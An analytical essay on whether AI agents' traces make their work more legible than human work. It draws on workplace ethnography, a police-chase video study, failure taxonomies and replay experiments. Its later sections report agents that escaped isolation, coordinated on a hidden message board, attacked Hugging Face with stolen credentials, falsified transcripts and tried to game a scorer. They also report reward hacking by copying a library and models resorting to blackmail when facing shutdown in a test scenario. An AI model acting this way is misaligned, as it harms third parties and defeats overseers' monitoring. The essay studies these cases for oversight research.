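The anthropologist Julian Orr, in *Talking about Machines* (1996), studied the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. The company's manuals told them which tests to run for each error code. The technicians often found this inadequate and relied on stories about difficult repairs, which they told each other over meals. In one story, a change to a circuit board meant that a short circuit in one part of the machine could produce an error code for a different part. The machine's log would have recorded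 the code correctly, but a reader who trusted the manual would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

Agents depend on error messages too, and the staff who run the underlying systems may know that a message has a local meaning. For example, "Account not found" might mean only that the database is going through its nightly update at two. At least some of this knowledge can be written down. Xerox later built a database called Eureka where technicians shared their tips, and a company could put similar tips in an agent's instructions. But the company would first have to learn of them, and people seldom mention things they have come to take for granted.

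### A police chase on video

Readers can also disagree about the same facts. In March 2001, police near Atlanta tried to stop Victor Harris for driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55. He fled, and after a chase of about nine miles, Officer Timothy Scott rammed his car. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down, and he sued.

In 2007, the US Supreme Court decided *Scott v. Harris*, a case about a car chase that cameras in the police cars had filmed. Eight of the nine justices concluded that no reasonable jury could watch the video and believe Harris's account. They put the video on the Court's website and said they were happy to let it "speak for itself". The ninth, Justice Stevens, watched the same video and thought it supported Harris.

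Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans from a large online panel. They first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, then watched about six minutes of footage with sound. About 75 per cent agreed that the danger justified ramming the car, and 74 per cent thought Harris was more at fault than the police. But 45 per cent thought the chase had not been worth the danger to the public.

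The averages differed between groups. Viewers rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Black viewers | White viewers | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death | 4.42 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 5.14 |
| The chase was not worth the danger to the public | 3.87 | 3.04 | 3.55 | 2.70 |
| The danger justified ending the chase as Scott did | 3.51 | 4.55 | 4.07 | 4.82 |

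The groups agreed most about how dangerous Harris's driving was, and less about whether the police should have chased him or rammed his car. Kahan and colleagues attribute the differences to people's tendency to see disputed facts in ways that fit their group's values. They argue that the meaning of facts is obvious only to people who share a background understanding of society.

The study has limits. Only about 80 of the viewers, or 6 per cent, were Black. The viewers' measured characteristics, including race, income and politics, together accounted for at most 14 per cent of the variation in their answers, so people within each group also disagreed a good deal. The viewers judged alone, whereas jurors might have persuaded one another. The video did settle many things, such as who rammed whom, and most viewers in every group thought that Harris had been a danger.

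An agent's trace could show which payment the agent made first, but not whether a workaround was sensible or evasive. The same is true of a recording of a clerk at work.

### Why an agent stops after ten steps

The best evidence about the circumstances in which agents work comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 per cent said it ran for fewer than five.

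In a trace, such a run might simply end, or wait for someone's approval. A reader might conclude that the agent had finished or got stuck. In interviews, the teams said they had deliberately limited the number of steps because some tasks were complex, the model might plan differently each time, and users could not always wait. Sixteen of the 20 teams also set the order of the main tasks in advance, because they preferred an agent they could control to one that could do more.

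These reasons were the developers' judgements about risk. The harness could record that it had stopped the agent after ten steps, and perhaps the setting that caused this, but it would not record the meeting at which somebody chose ten. Pan and colleagues had to ask the developers for their reasons, as a researcher would have to ask why a hospital lets a nurse adjust one drug but not another.

They recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and they warn against using their percentages as estimates for agents in general. Agents have also become more capable since 2025, so teams may now set higher limits. A limit of 100 steps would still need explaining, so the relevant finding does not depend on the exact number.

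### The people around the agent

When a person contributes to an agent's work, the trace may record only the result. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74 per cent relied on people to check the output. In one interviewed team, the agent suggests a repair to a computer system and an engineer carries it out. A nurse might spend half an hour comparing an agent's draft with a patient's notes before she clicks "approve". If the trace contains only the click, a reader could credit the agent with a good result that depended on her review.

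Sociologists know this problem from human work. Star and Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always see it through indicators that someone has chosen. People may see a clean house without noticing the domestic worker who cleaned it, and they see nurses but overlook much of what nurses do. Much hidden work consists of getting things back on track after something unexpected, and it is easy to miss because nothing seems to have gone wrong when it succeeds. Such work is central to Safety-II, and around an agent it may fall largely to people whose work nobody records.

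Companies can count how often people step in and how many cycles of work a request takes, but these counts need interpretation too. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) is a software company's account of using its own agent system on two of its products. On average, people intervened 2.9 times per request, and each request took 7.8 cycles of work by the system and by people. According to the company, a high number of cycles may mean that the task was complex or that it was ambiguous. The number alone cannot show whether the task needed better instructions, as an ambiguous one does, or only more time, as a complex one may.

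In *Making Work Visible*, Suchman (1995) asks who benefits when someone describes work that used to go unnoticed. She quotes the sociologist David Wellman's remark that how people work is "one of the best kept secrets in America". In one of her cases, a senior lawyer at a law firm considered entering documents in a database mindless, although the people who did it had to use judgement. A fuller description of their work could win them recognition, but it could also help the firm control the work or send it elsewhere.

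The same question arises for people who work with agents. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80 per cent of builders gave higher productivity as a reason for using agents, and 72 per cent gave fewer hours of human work. A company decides whose work to record, and if it wants to show such savings, it has little reason to record the nurse's half hour. If it does, the log could show how much the agent depends on her, but managers could also use it to make her approve drafts faster.

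### When every step succeeds

A run can also go wrong without leaving an error in the trace. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues built an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. Developers can test an agent's program code within minutes, but this team learns of the agent's mistakes only from later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

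Suppose such an agent requests approval for a knee operation scheduled for January. It finds a valid policy, matches the doctor's notes to the insurer's criteria and submits the form. Every tool returns a success, and the insurer approves the operation. But the patient's employer is changing insurers on 1 January, so the approval will not cover the operation. The patient mentioned the change to a nurse, but nobody entered it in any system.

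The agent's report to the clinic agrees with the trace, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Inspecting each step would not reveal it either, because each step was correct for the policy the agent found, and that policy was the wrong one for January. Hollnagel warns that people who look for deviations from the plan tend to treat continuous work as a series of separate events. This habit is easy to fall into when reading a trace, because a trace is already divided into steps.

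A human administrator who worked from the same documents would have made the same mistake and left an equally tidy file. She might have been more likely to hear about the change if she shared an office with the nurse or telephoned the patient. The two workers differ in how many informal sources of information they have, and a log of the administrator's computer would not have shown hers either.

This is a particular problem for anyone who studies normal work. The archive would list the run as a success at least until January, so researchers who collected successful runs to learn why things go right might include it as a model of fast approval.

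### The context window as a list of what the agent was given

An agent can use only what its model learned in training and what is in its context window, and the harness can save that window at every step. An investigator can therefore get a full record of what the agent was given for the task, which nobody could make for a human worker.

The police chase shows how valuable such a list could be. The viewers in the study read that Officer Scott did not know why his colleagues had first tried to stop Harris, or whether the police had blocked every intersection. These facts matter to any judgement of what he did, but the video could not establish them, and the viewers could rely on them only because both sides in the lawsuit accepted them. If Scott had been an agent with a complete trace, an investigator could have searched his context windows for this information.

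In the insurance case, she could search the record for the new insurer's name. If it wasn't there, the agent almost certainly did not have the information, since a private arrangement between an employer and an insurer is unlikely to have been in the model's training data. If the name did appear, the agent had received the information and submitted the request anyway. On this point the agent is clearly more legible than a person, because inquiries into human work often have to rely on the word of the person involved, who may have forgotten or may have reason to lie.

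However, the search works only for someone who already knows what to look for, which means knowing something about the patient's life that the agent didn't. The context window contains only what the agent received, and a reader can't check for every fact that it didn't receive. If she has never heard about the change of insurer, the documents will look complete to her.

Sometimes a team leaves information out on purpose. One team told Pan and colleagues that its agent reaches the company's live systems only through software that hides their details. This is a sensible precaution, but the context window then contains a simplified version of those systems, and a reader with only the trace cannot tell what the software hid.

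The list also omits what the model learned in training, just as it would omit a clerk's schooling and experience. The insurance agent's documents may require treatment to be "medically necessary", but how the model applies those words depends partly on texts it learned from years earlier. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which they could not inspect. Some kept an older model running because a newer one had disrupted the agent built around it. If the same instructions work with one model and fail with another, the context window cannot contain everything that determines what an agent does.

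Finally, the window contains the agent's instructions but not the reasons for them. About half of the agents in the survey had standing instructions of fewer than 500 tokens, but 12 per cent had more than 10,000. Interviews suggested that the long ones had usually grown over time, as teams added safeguards, exceptions and company policies. One line might forbid the agent to submit more than three requests an hour to a certain insurer. The rule could come from a contract, a complaint, or a fault in the insurer's website that has since been repaired. As with the shop's refund limit, whether a workaround is a useful adjustment depends on the reason for the rule.

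Optimists can answer that instructions are text files, so a team can save every change with its date, author and reason, as programmers commonly do with code. A team that did this carefully would have a better account of why it gave an agent its task than most managers could give of their instructions to staff. But people would be writing those reasons for colleagues who remember what prompted the change, so they might leave out context that later readers need.

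## Can anyone read and interpret records on this scale?

A manager could read the nine-line trace of the refund in a few minutes. But a company that runs thousands of agents, or lets a few work for days, may collect more text than its staff could read in years. To understand such a record, someone has to find the passages that matter and work out what they mean. Wang and colleagues add that any conclusion from a log needs a standard to judge the run against and a way to check the result.

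### Sorting failures into types

Traces are easier to manage if a reader can sort their failures into types. Several recent papers do this with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 for groups of agents that work together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST organises 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes three broad categories: system design issues, such as an agent violating its assigned role; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's message; and verification problems, such as a result that no agent checked properly.

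A language model labelled the traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels matched experts' labels with 94 per cent accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In that paper's own use of MAST, exact agreement on the main label was lower, at 87.5 per cent. These figures suggest that a model can apply the list much as experts do, but a correct label may not identify the cause of the failure.

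*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) shows why. It applied MAST to both successful and failed runs and counted how often an agent had approved a faulty result. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones, so it is a fairly useful sign of failure. With GPT-OSS-120B, it happened in 94 per cent of failed runs but also in 50 per cent of successful ones, presumably because a later step often corrected the error. *Ask Your Advisor* labelled only failed runs. Anyone who read only failed runs would see a wrong approval in nearly every GPT-OSS run and might blame it for the failure, without knowing that it was also common in successful runs.

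The list also fits some systems better than others. Cemri and colleagues developed it from agents that share a workspace, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that some of its types, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Other failures are hard to classify because the run finishes without any error signal, which *MAESTRO* (2026) found happens often. It also found that different models could disagree about the cause of the same failure. The models saw only each run's final answer and the correct answer, so they might have agreed more often if they had read the traces.

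### Finding a planted fault

When a run fails in practice, nobody can be sure of the cause, which makes it hard to score a reader's diagnosis. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, therefore caused the faults themselves. They took five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that evaluates job applicants. They ran each on five inputs, once normally and once with each of ten faults, which gave 275 traces. Software confirmed that each fault had left a sign in its trace. They then removed the labels and asked five language models to rank the most likely faults and identify the component responsible.

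The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing. It identified the right component 31 per cent of the time, and both the fault and the component 22 per cent of the time. Its accuracy depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Sign in the trace | Runs in which the right fault was among the model's top three |
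|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | An explicit error | 24 of 25 |
| A tool responds late | A delay of about 15 seconds | 11 of 25 |
| An agent keeps repeating a call | At least three identical calls | 2 of 25 |
| A tool returns corrupted data | Output that differs from the normal run | 4 of 25 |
| A safety check approves a forbidden request | A recorded "pass" | 1 of 25 |

Some of these scores probably reflect the models more than the traces. A short program could find three identical calls, but Zhang and colleagues left such programs to future work. The wrongly approved request is a deeper problem because a mistaken "pass" looks the same as a correct one to any reader who does not know the policy. Similarly, two refunds of £60 look routine to a reader who does not know what the £100 limit was for.

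Giving the model the normal run on the same input for comparison sometimes helped. For one of the smaller models, this raised the detection of oversized inputs by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It did not help with the wrongly approved requests. An experienced clerk has a similar advantage over a newcomer because she knows what an ordinary day looks like.

When the researchers reran DeepSeek-v4-pro on the same traces, 48 per cent of its first choices changed, although its overall accuracy moved by less than a point. A company could therefore see stable average accuracy and still get a different explanation of a particular failure when it reran the model. The study used general-purpose models without special training and included none from OpenAI or Anthropic, so models that interpret traces better may already exist. Earlier benchmarks such as TRAIL concentrate on mistakes in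 an agent's own actions and reasoning, whereas the faults in this study came from the agent's surroundings.

The study did not test human readers either. The median trace contained about 108,000 tokens, roughly 80,000 words of English, so a person at 250 words a minute would have needed more than five hours to read it. Few organisations would pay someone to read the trace of every failed run, let alone every successful one.

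### Cheating behind good scores

Reading the logs can still reveal things that the results alone don't show. After one of its evaluations went badly wrong in July 2026, OpenAI used its latest methods to review the reasoning text, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. In one training run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely. The review also found that various kinds of cheating had increased during the training of the model behind the July incident.

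Anyone who had investigated only failures would have missed the copied library, because it counted as a success. This is the practical reason to study successful runs, and it supports the optimist's claim that agents' records make such study possible. A company would struggle to search years of its employees' work for a habit it had only just learned to recognise. But the evidence had existed throughout the training, and OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight made such behaviour easier to find.

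### A message board that staff had already seen

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well models can attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board inside an internal software service. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

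Staff had seen signs of such behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI's technical report says that by 26 May an internal team had observed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to ExploitGym agents communicating this way, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When OpenAI dealt with a related security breach in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much it mattered.

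The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI's staff connected the agents to the attack only when the two companies compared what they had found, because OpenAI's own logs had not been enough.

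Human organisations also overlook warnings in their own files, so this is partly a familiar management failure. But agents make it more likely, because they can produce records much faster than people can decide which ones deserve attention.

### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning text.

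At one minute each, 70,000 messages and files would take about 1,167 hours to read, or 29 forty-hour weeks. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

Many of the messages would also take longer than a minute to interpret. The agent that founded the board began with a request for help that ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The investigators could interpret this because they had the agent's transcript. The agent had concluded that its task was impossible because no other part of the program it was attacking used the faulty code's output. Other agents often responded sensibly to messages that looked too brief to understand, and METR suggests this was because they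 ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Their messages resembled Garfinkel's clinic folders, in which staff left out whatever their colleagues already knew. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Their view of the incident changed as they received more data. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and later estimated that these covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for every agent that had used the board. METR then tested the new set by picking 100 random messages and looking for the actions that had produced them.

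| Question | What the investigators found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the messages? | The exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages | The records cover a little over 90 per cent of activity on the board |
| When did things happen? | Times for individual actions, usually accurate to within minutes | A few times may be wrong by hours |
| Did any agent warn a person? | Three to six agents briefly considered it, and none did | An AI reader carried out the search and may have missed cases |
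| Why did many agents stop at once early on 12 July? | Something outside the agents probably ended their runs | Nobody told the investigators what it was |

The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated the other times from those. Even these unusually full records lacked exact times, which a trace is supposed to contain.

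METR also found that agents had falsified at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, so that they showed one command where the computer had run another. The reasoning text suggests that the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not people. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means different logs or different attempts.

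This weakens the second step in the case for legibility, that a harness can record an agent's actions without relying on anyone's honesty. That is true only if the agent cannot interfere with the recording software. People falsify records too, for example by tapping the keyboard over lunch to look busy, but a clerk would rarely know how to make the payment system log a refund she had not made.

### What the agents were after

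METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The actions alone would have suggested the opposite, since breaking into a company that stores test data looks like a search for the answers. But the reasoning text shows that the agents already had a way to produce correct answers. They attacked largely because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by the wrong method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

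The evidence about individual agents is rougher. METR had AI readers examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag every motive each agent expressed. The readers tagged 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When asked to choose one main motive per agent, the readers chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other runs for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the tags closely.

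OpenAI instead explains the attack as an attempt to find or steal the tasks' solutions. Both explanations fit some of the agents, and an agent could have had both motives. Still, two teams with access to the same reasoning text gave different motives as their main explanation, much as viewers of the Georgia car chase disagreed about the same video.

Part of the explanation was also missing from the transcripts. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this taught them to communicate in unofficial ways too. It also found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22 per cent of tasks that no model had ever solved. An agent might write in its reasoning that its task seemed impossible, but it could hardly write about how training had shaped it, or that hundreds of other agents were in the same position. According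 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that a full investigation, including causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### When models do the reading

Three people could cover so much material in six days only because AI agents did most of the reading. METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing many others, and spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents searched each stretch of transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated what they found from 1 to 5. The investigators then read a selection themselves. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI, but that its AI readers were often unreliable.

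One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls, and a later search designed to find them still missed some, including those by the agent that had founded the board. The results also depended on definitions. A strict search found that at least 20 per cent of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, gave about 50 per cent.

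The most troubling errors were in judgement. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out lies in the analysis, though it noticed none.

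METR's readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which gave the investigators a second long record to interpret. They could have had another model check it, but then someone would have had to check that model. If all the readers use the same model, their agreement proves little, just as Garfinkel could not have relied on agreement between two coders who shared his assumptions about clinics.

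People can stop this regress by checking a random sample themselves. Suppose an investigator compares 300 randomly chosen claims by the AI reader with the transcript and finds no mistakes. She can then be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all its claims are wrong. The check would take 50 hours at ten minutes a claim, which is feasible for a serious incident.

However, checking the reader's claims does not show what it overlooked. The investigator also has to sample passages in which it reported nothing, and she may need a great many. If one such passage in 1,000 contains something important, a sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of including none of the important ones. Planting known faults in the transcripts is more efficient. If she planted 50 and the reader found 30, she would have a rough idea of how many real ones it had missed, provided that the real ones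 were equally easy to spot.

Checking a sample cannot settle a question of interpretation either. The investigator can confirm that the agent submitted the code and wrote the description, but she has to judge for herself whether approval by other agents makes the act less serious.

### Scarce observers and scarce readers

Observers of human work, by contrast, can usually make sense of what they see, but there are few of them and they see very little. A cockpit audit covers only a small sample of flights, and the observer of the emergency doctors watched one shift for each doctor. Nobody can go back and look at the other shifts. When METR's investigators learned on their third visit that agents had falsified tool calls, they could search all the transcripts for further cases. An observer who learned of a new kind of shortcut after a cockpit audit could search only her notes.

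An observer also understands much of the work while she watches it. The pilot in the spare seat knows the airline's procedures and can tell a sensible shortcut from a dangerous one. Her description of the flight is short enough for a colleague to read. An agent's trace can be recorded without an observer, but someone then has to work out most of what it means afterward, and that reader may know nothing about the job.

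The Hugging Face incident is an extreme case. Many agents, such as those in the survey by Pan and colleagues that stopped within ten steps, leave far shorter records. A customer service supervisor could read the traces of 50 randomly chosen refunds in just over four hours, at five minutes each. An airline needs to put a trained observer on 50 flights to get a sample of the same size.

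## Can rerunning an agent replace interviewing a worker?

The optimist can make a better argument from experiments than from complete logs. If the shop's manager suspects that something in the context window led the agent to split the refund, she can remove it, run the agent again from the same point and see what it does. This method, called replay, doesn't depend on the agent's own explanation, whereas she would have to ask a clerk, who might not know the reason.

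### Questioning employers and questioning an algorithm

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made this argument about the law in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). To prove discrimination in hiring, a court has to establish why an employer rejected someone. The employer may lie, or may sincerely give the wrong reason. With a complex algorithm, anyone with access can run it, change one feature of an applicant and run it again, even though nobody can tell from the code what it will do. They call such experiments impossible with humans.

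Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the four, had already experimented on employers, but it took far more work. His *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) compares two studies he co-wrote. For the one on hiring, he and Marianne Bertrand invented a large bank of résumés and gave half of them distinctively Black names. They collected job advertisements every day, faxed applications, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited for employers to call. It took months to get any data to analyse. Résumés with white names received 50 per cent more calls for interview.

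The other study examined an algorithm that had affected roughly 100 million people and that health systems used to find the sickest patients. Mullainathan compares the audit to asking the algorithm hundreds of thousands of times what it would do with a patient. The algorithm rated Black patients as lower risk than equally sick white patients because it measured sickness by spending, and society spends less on Black patients. Correcting this would more than double the number of Black patients who receive extra help.

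The two studies also differed in what they could show about a single decision-maker. The résumé study found discrimination on average, but could not show that any particular firm was at fault. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names might well notice, whereas an algorithm can assess the same patient any number of times without storing the earlier assessments.

Kleinberg and colleagues say all this depends on requiring companies to store the algorithm, its inputs and its training data, and to let investigators use them. Without such rules, they think, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now.

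### A hundred reruns with a document and a hundred without

Unlike a hiring algorithm, which takes a fixed list of facts and returns a score, an agent takes a long text and acts many times. It may also act differently on each rerun, because chance partly determines which tokens the model outputs, so a single rerun proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that restores the agent's input at a chosen step and makes one change, which can be to an action, a tool's result, the earlier conversation or the model itself. The software then lets the agent continue many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. It can also let the agent decide again with nothing changed.

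Suppose the shop's harness also put an old page of staff tips into the context window, and one tip read, "Process large refunds in parts." The manager suspects that this page influenced the agent. She restores the context window as it was just after the error about the £100 limit, then runs the agent 100 times with the page and 100 times without it. The runs use simulated tools, so no money moves.

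| The agent's next action | With the page | Without the page |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the refund | 62 | 24 |
| Asks a manager | 31 | 70 |
| Does something else | 7 | 6 |

The page raised the rate of splitting by 38 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 25 to 51 points, so chance is a poor explanation. No interview could have told the manager this with such confidence, because a clerk cannot serve the same customer again with no memory of the first time.

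She still cannot be sure that the page caused the split in the original run. If the rates in the table are right, at most 24 of the 62 splits would have happened without the page, so the page caused at least 38 of them, or 61 per cent. The original split may have been one of the others. The agent also split the refund 24 times without the page, so something else can lead it to do so. The experiment does not show what that is, whether splitting the refund was wrong, or whether the page would matter with another customer.

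Removing the page also shortened the input, which might itself have had an effect. The manager could check this with another 100 runs, with an unrelated page of the same length in its place. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) list this substitution as one of four useful changes to an agent's history, along with repairing an earlier error, planting one, and attributing the same words to a different source. On the last, they cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models were far more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user or a tool than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

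Causes can also work together. If the agent split refunds only when it had both the page and an angry customer, removing either would stop the splitting, so each would seem wholly responsible. Shah's software can divide the responsibility by testing many combinations. In a simulated failure that occurred only when two steps both went wrong, it assigned those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing.

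### Replay with real models

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee ran a similar experiment on a large scale in *Bridge Evidence* (2026). Their agent, built on a small open-weight model, answered questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search, which gave 23,322 comparisons. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. Without that document, the agent did not know whose party to look up.

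Deleting a document made the run worse in about 37 per cent of cases, judged by the answer, the next search and the number of turns. Almost all of these documents had failed to help a model that was given only the document and the question. But that model got little help from any document, so this was a crude test of whether a reader can spot which documents matter. The deletions also slightly improved the answers on average, and some of the apparent harm may be variation that any small change would cause.

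Replay can test diagnoses of failed runs, as well as documents. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated retailer's back office where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. They asked 13 models to read a failed run and replace one action, then had the original agent continue from that point five times. Because an agent may succeed on a second try without help, they also replayed its own action five times and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the correction. Across 62 failures, the best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over this control. There were five failures that no model could repair.

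This is a stricter test than asking whether a diagnosis sounds right or matches an expert's label. But a correction can work without addressing the original cause. A manager could prevent every split refund by raising the limit to £200 and still not know why the agent split this one.

### Which steps of the reasoning mattered?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the same idea to the text a model writes before it answers. They took 20 pieces of reasoning about hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. They excluded continuations that replaced the sentence with one of much the same meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the final answer more than sentences that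 did calculations, which often followed from a plan the model had already adopted.

The method can also test a stated motive. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a fictional scenario in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. Some models wrote that their survival took precedence over ethics. The researchers removed such sentences and resampled until the idea no longer came back, which took only a few attempts, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences planning the blackmail had much more effect. The sentences about survival were therefore poor evidence of a self-preservation motive, though the researchers acknowledge that the models may still have had one they did not express.

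Macar and colleagues also repeated Mullainathan's résumé experiment on a model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and changed only the name. They resampled the model's reasoning from each sentence to find which remarks affected the decision. Calling the candidate overqualified, for example, made a rejection more likely. When they compared candidates whose names suggested a Black woman or a White man, differences in which remarks appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the difference in decisions, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Models almost never mention a candidate's race or sex as a reason. The original experiment, which used faxed résumés, showed that names mattered to employers, but could not show what employers thought between reading a name and deciding not to call.

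Reading the text is a poor substitute for these experiments. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning, mostly about mathematics. One solution contained two similarly worded remarks that the model might have made an error. One made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Such consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 per cent of the total for one model.

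Du and colleagues then trained other models to find the consequential steps from the text alone. Of the steps these models ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential when the answer was wrong, but only 8 to 16 per cent were when it was right. If the same holds for agents at work, the text is least informative about the successful runs that Safety-II researchers want to learn from.

These experiments require a lot of computation. Sampling a hundred continuations from each of 144 sentences means generating 14,400 continuations for one piece of reasoning. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to analyzing reasoning afterward than to monitoring an agent as it works.

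### When a rerun points to the wrong step

Rerunning from a step also reruns everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look decisive. Mahale (2026) demonstrates this in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* with a simulated chain of four steps. The agent does something irrelevant, looks up a fact, does something else irrelevant, and then acts on the fact. If an investigator reruns the chain from the first step, the agent looks up the fact again and may get a different one. The average outcome changes by exactly as much as if the investigator had started from the lookup.

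Shah addresses this by choosing the latest step from which rerunning still changes the outcome. Mahale prefers to change one step and reuse the original random draws for the later ones. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always picked the final action, while Mahale's measure picked the lookup in 52. Mahale accepts both answers, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled and his own finds which step made the difference. Comparing runs with and without the page of tips avoids the problem, since the agent decides everything afresh in both sets.

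A result of zero is also ambiguous. In about one in ten of Mahale's simulated runs, the lookup affected the outcome in two ways that cancelled out exactly, so he measured no effect. If an agent always takes the same action at some step, letting it decide again will also show no effect, however much the work depends on that action. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model can often reach the right answer from its other steps after researchers have altered an important one. Much of normal work consists of steps that workers take every time and can repair when they fail, so an experimenter could easily mistake these steps for unimportant ones.

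### Why the same run may not happen twice

Most services let users set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token and give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers from commercial services still vary at this setting. The company's researchers sent one request to a large open-weight model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, as msuiche reports in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

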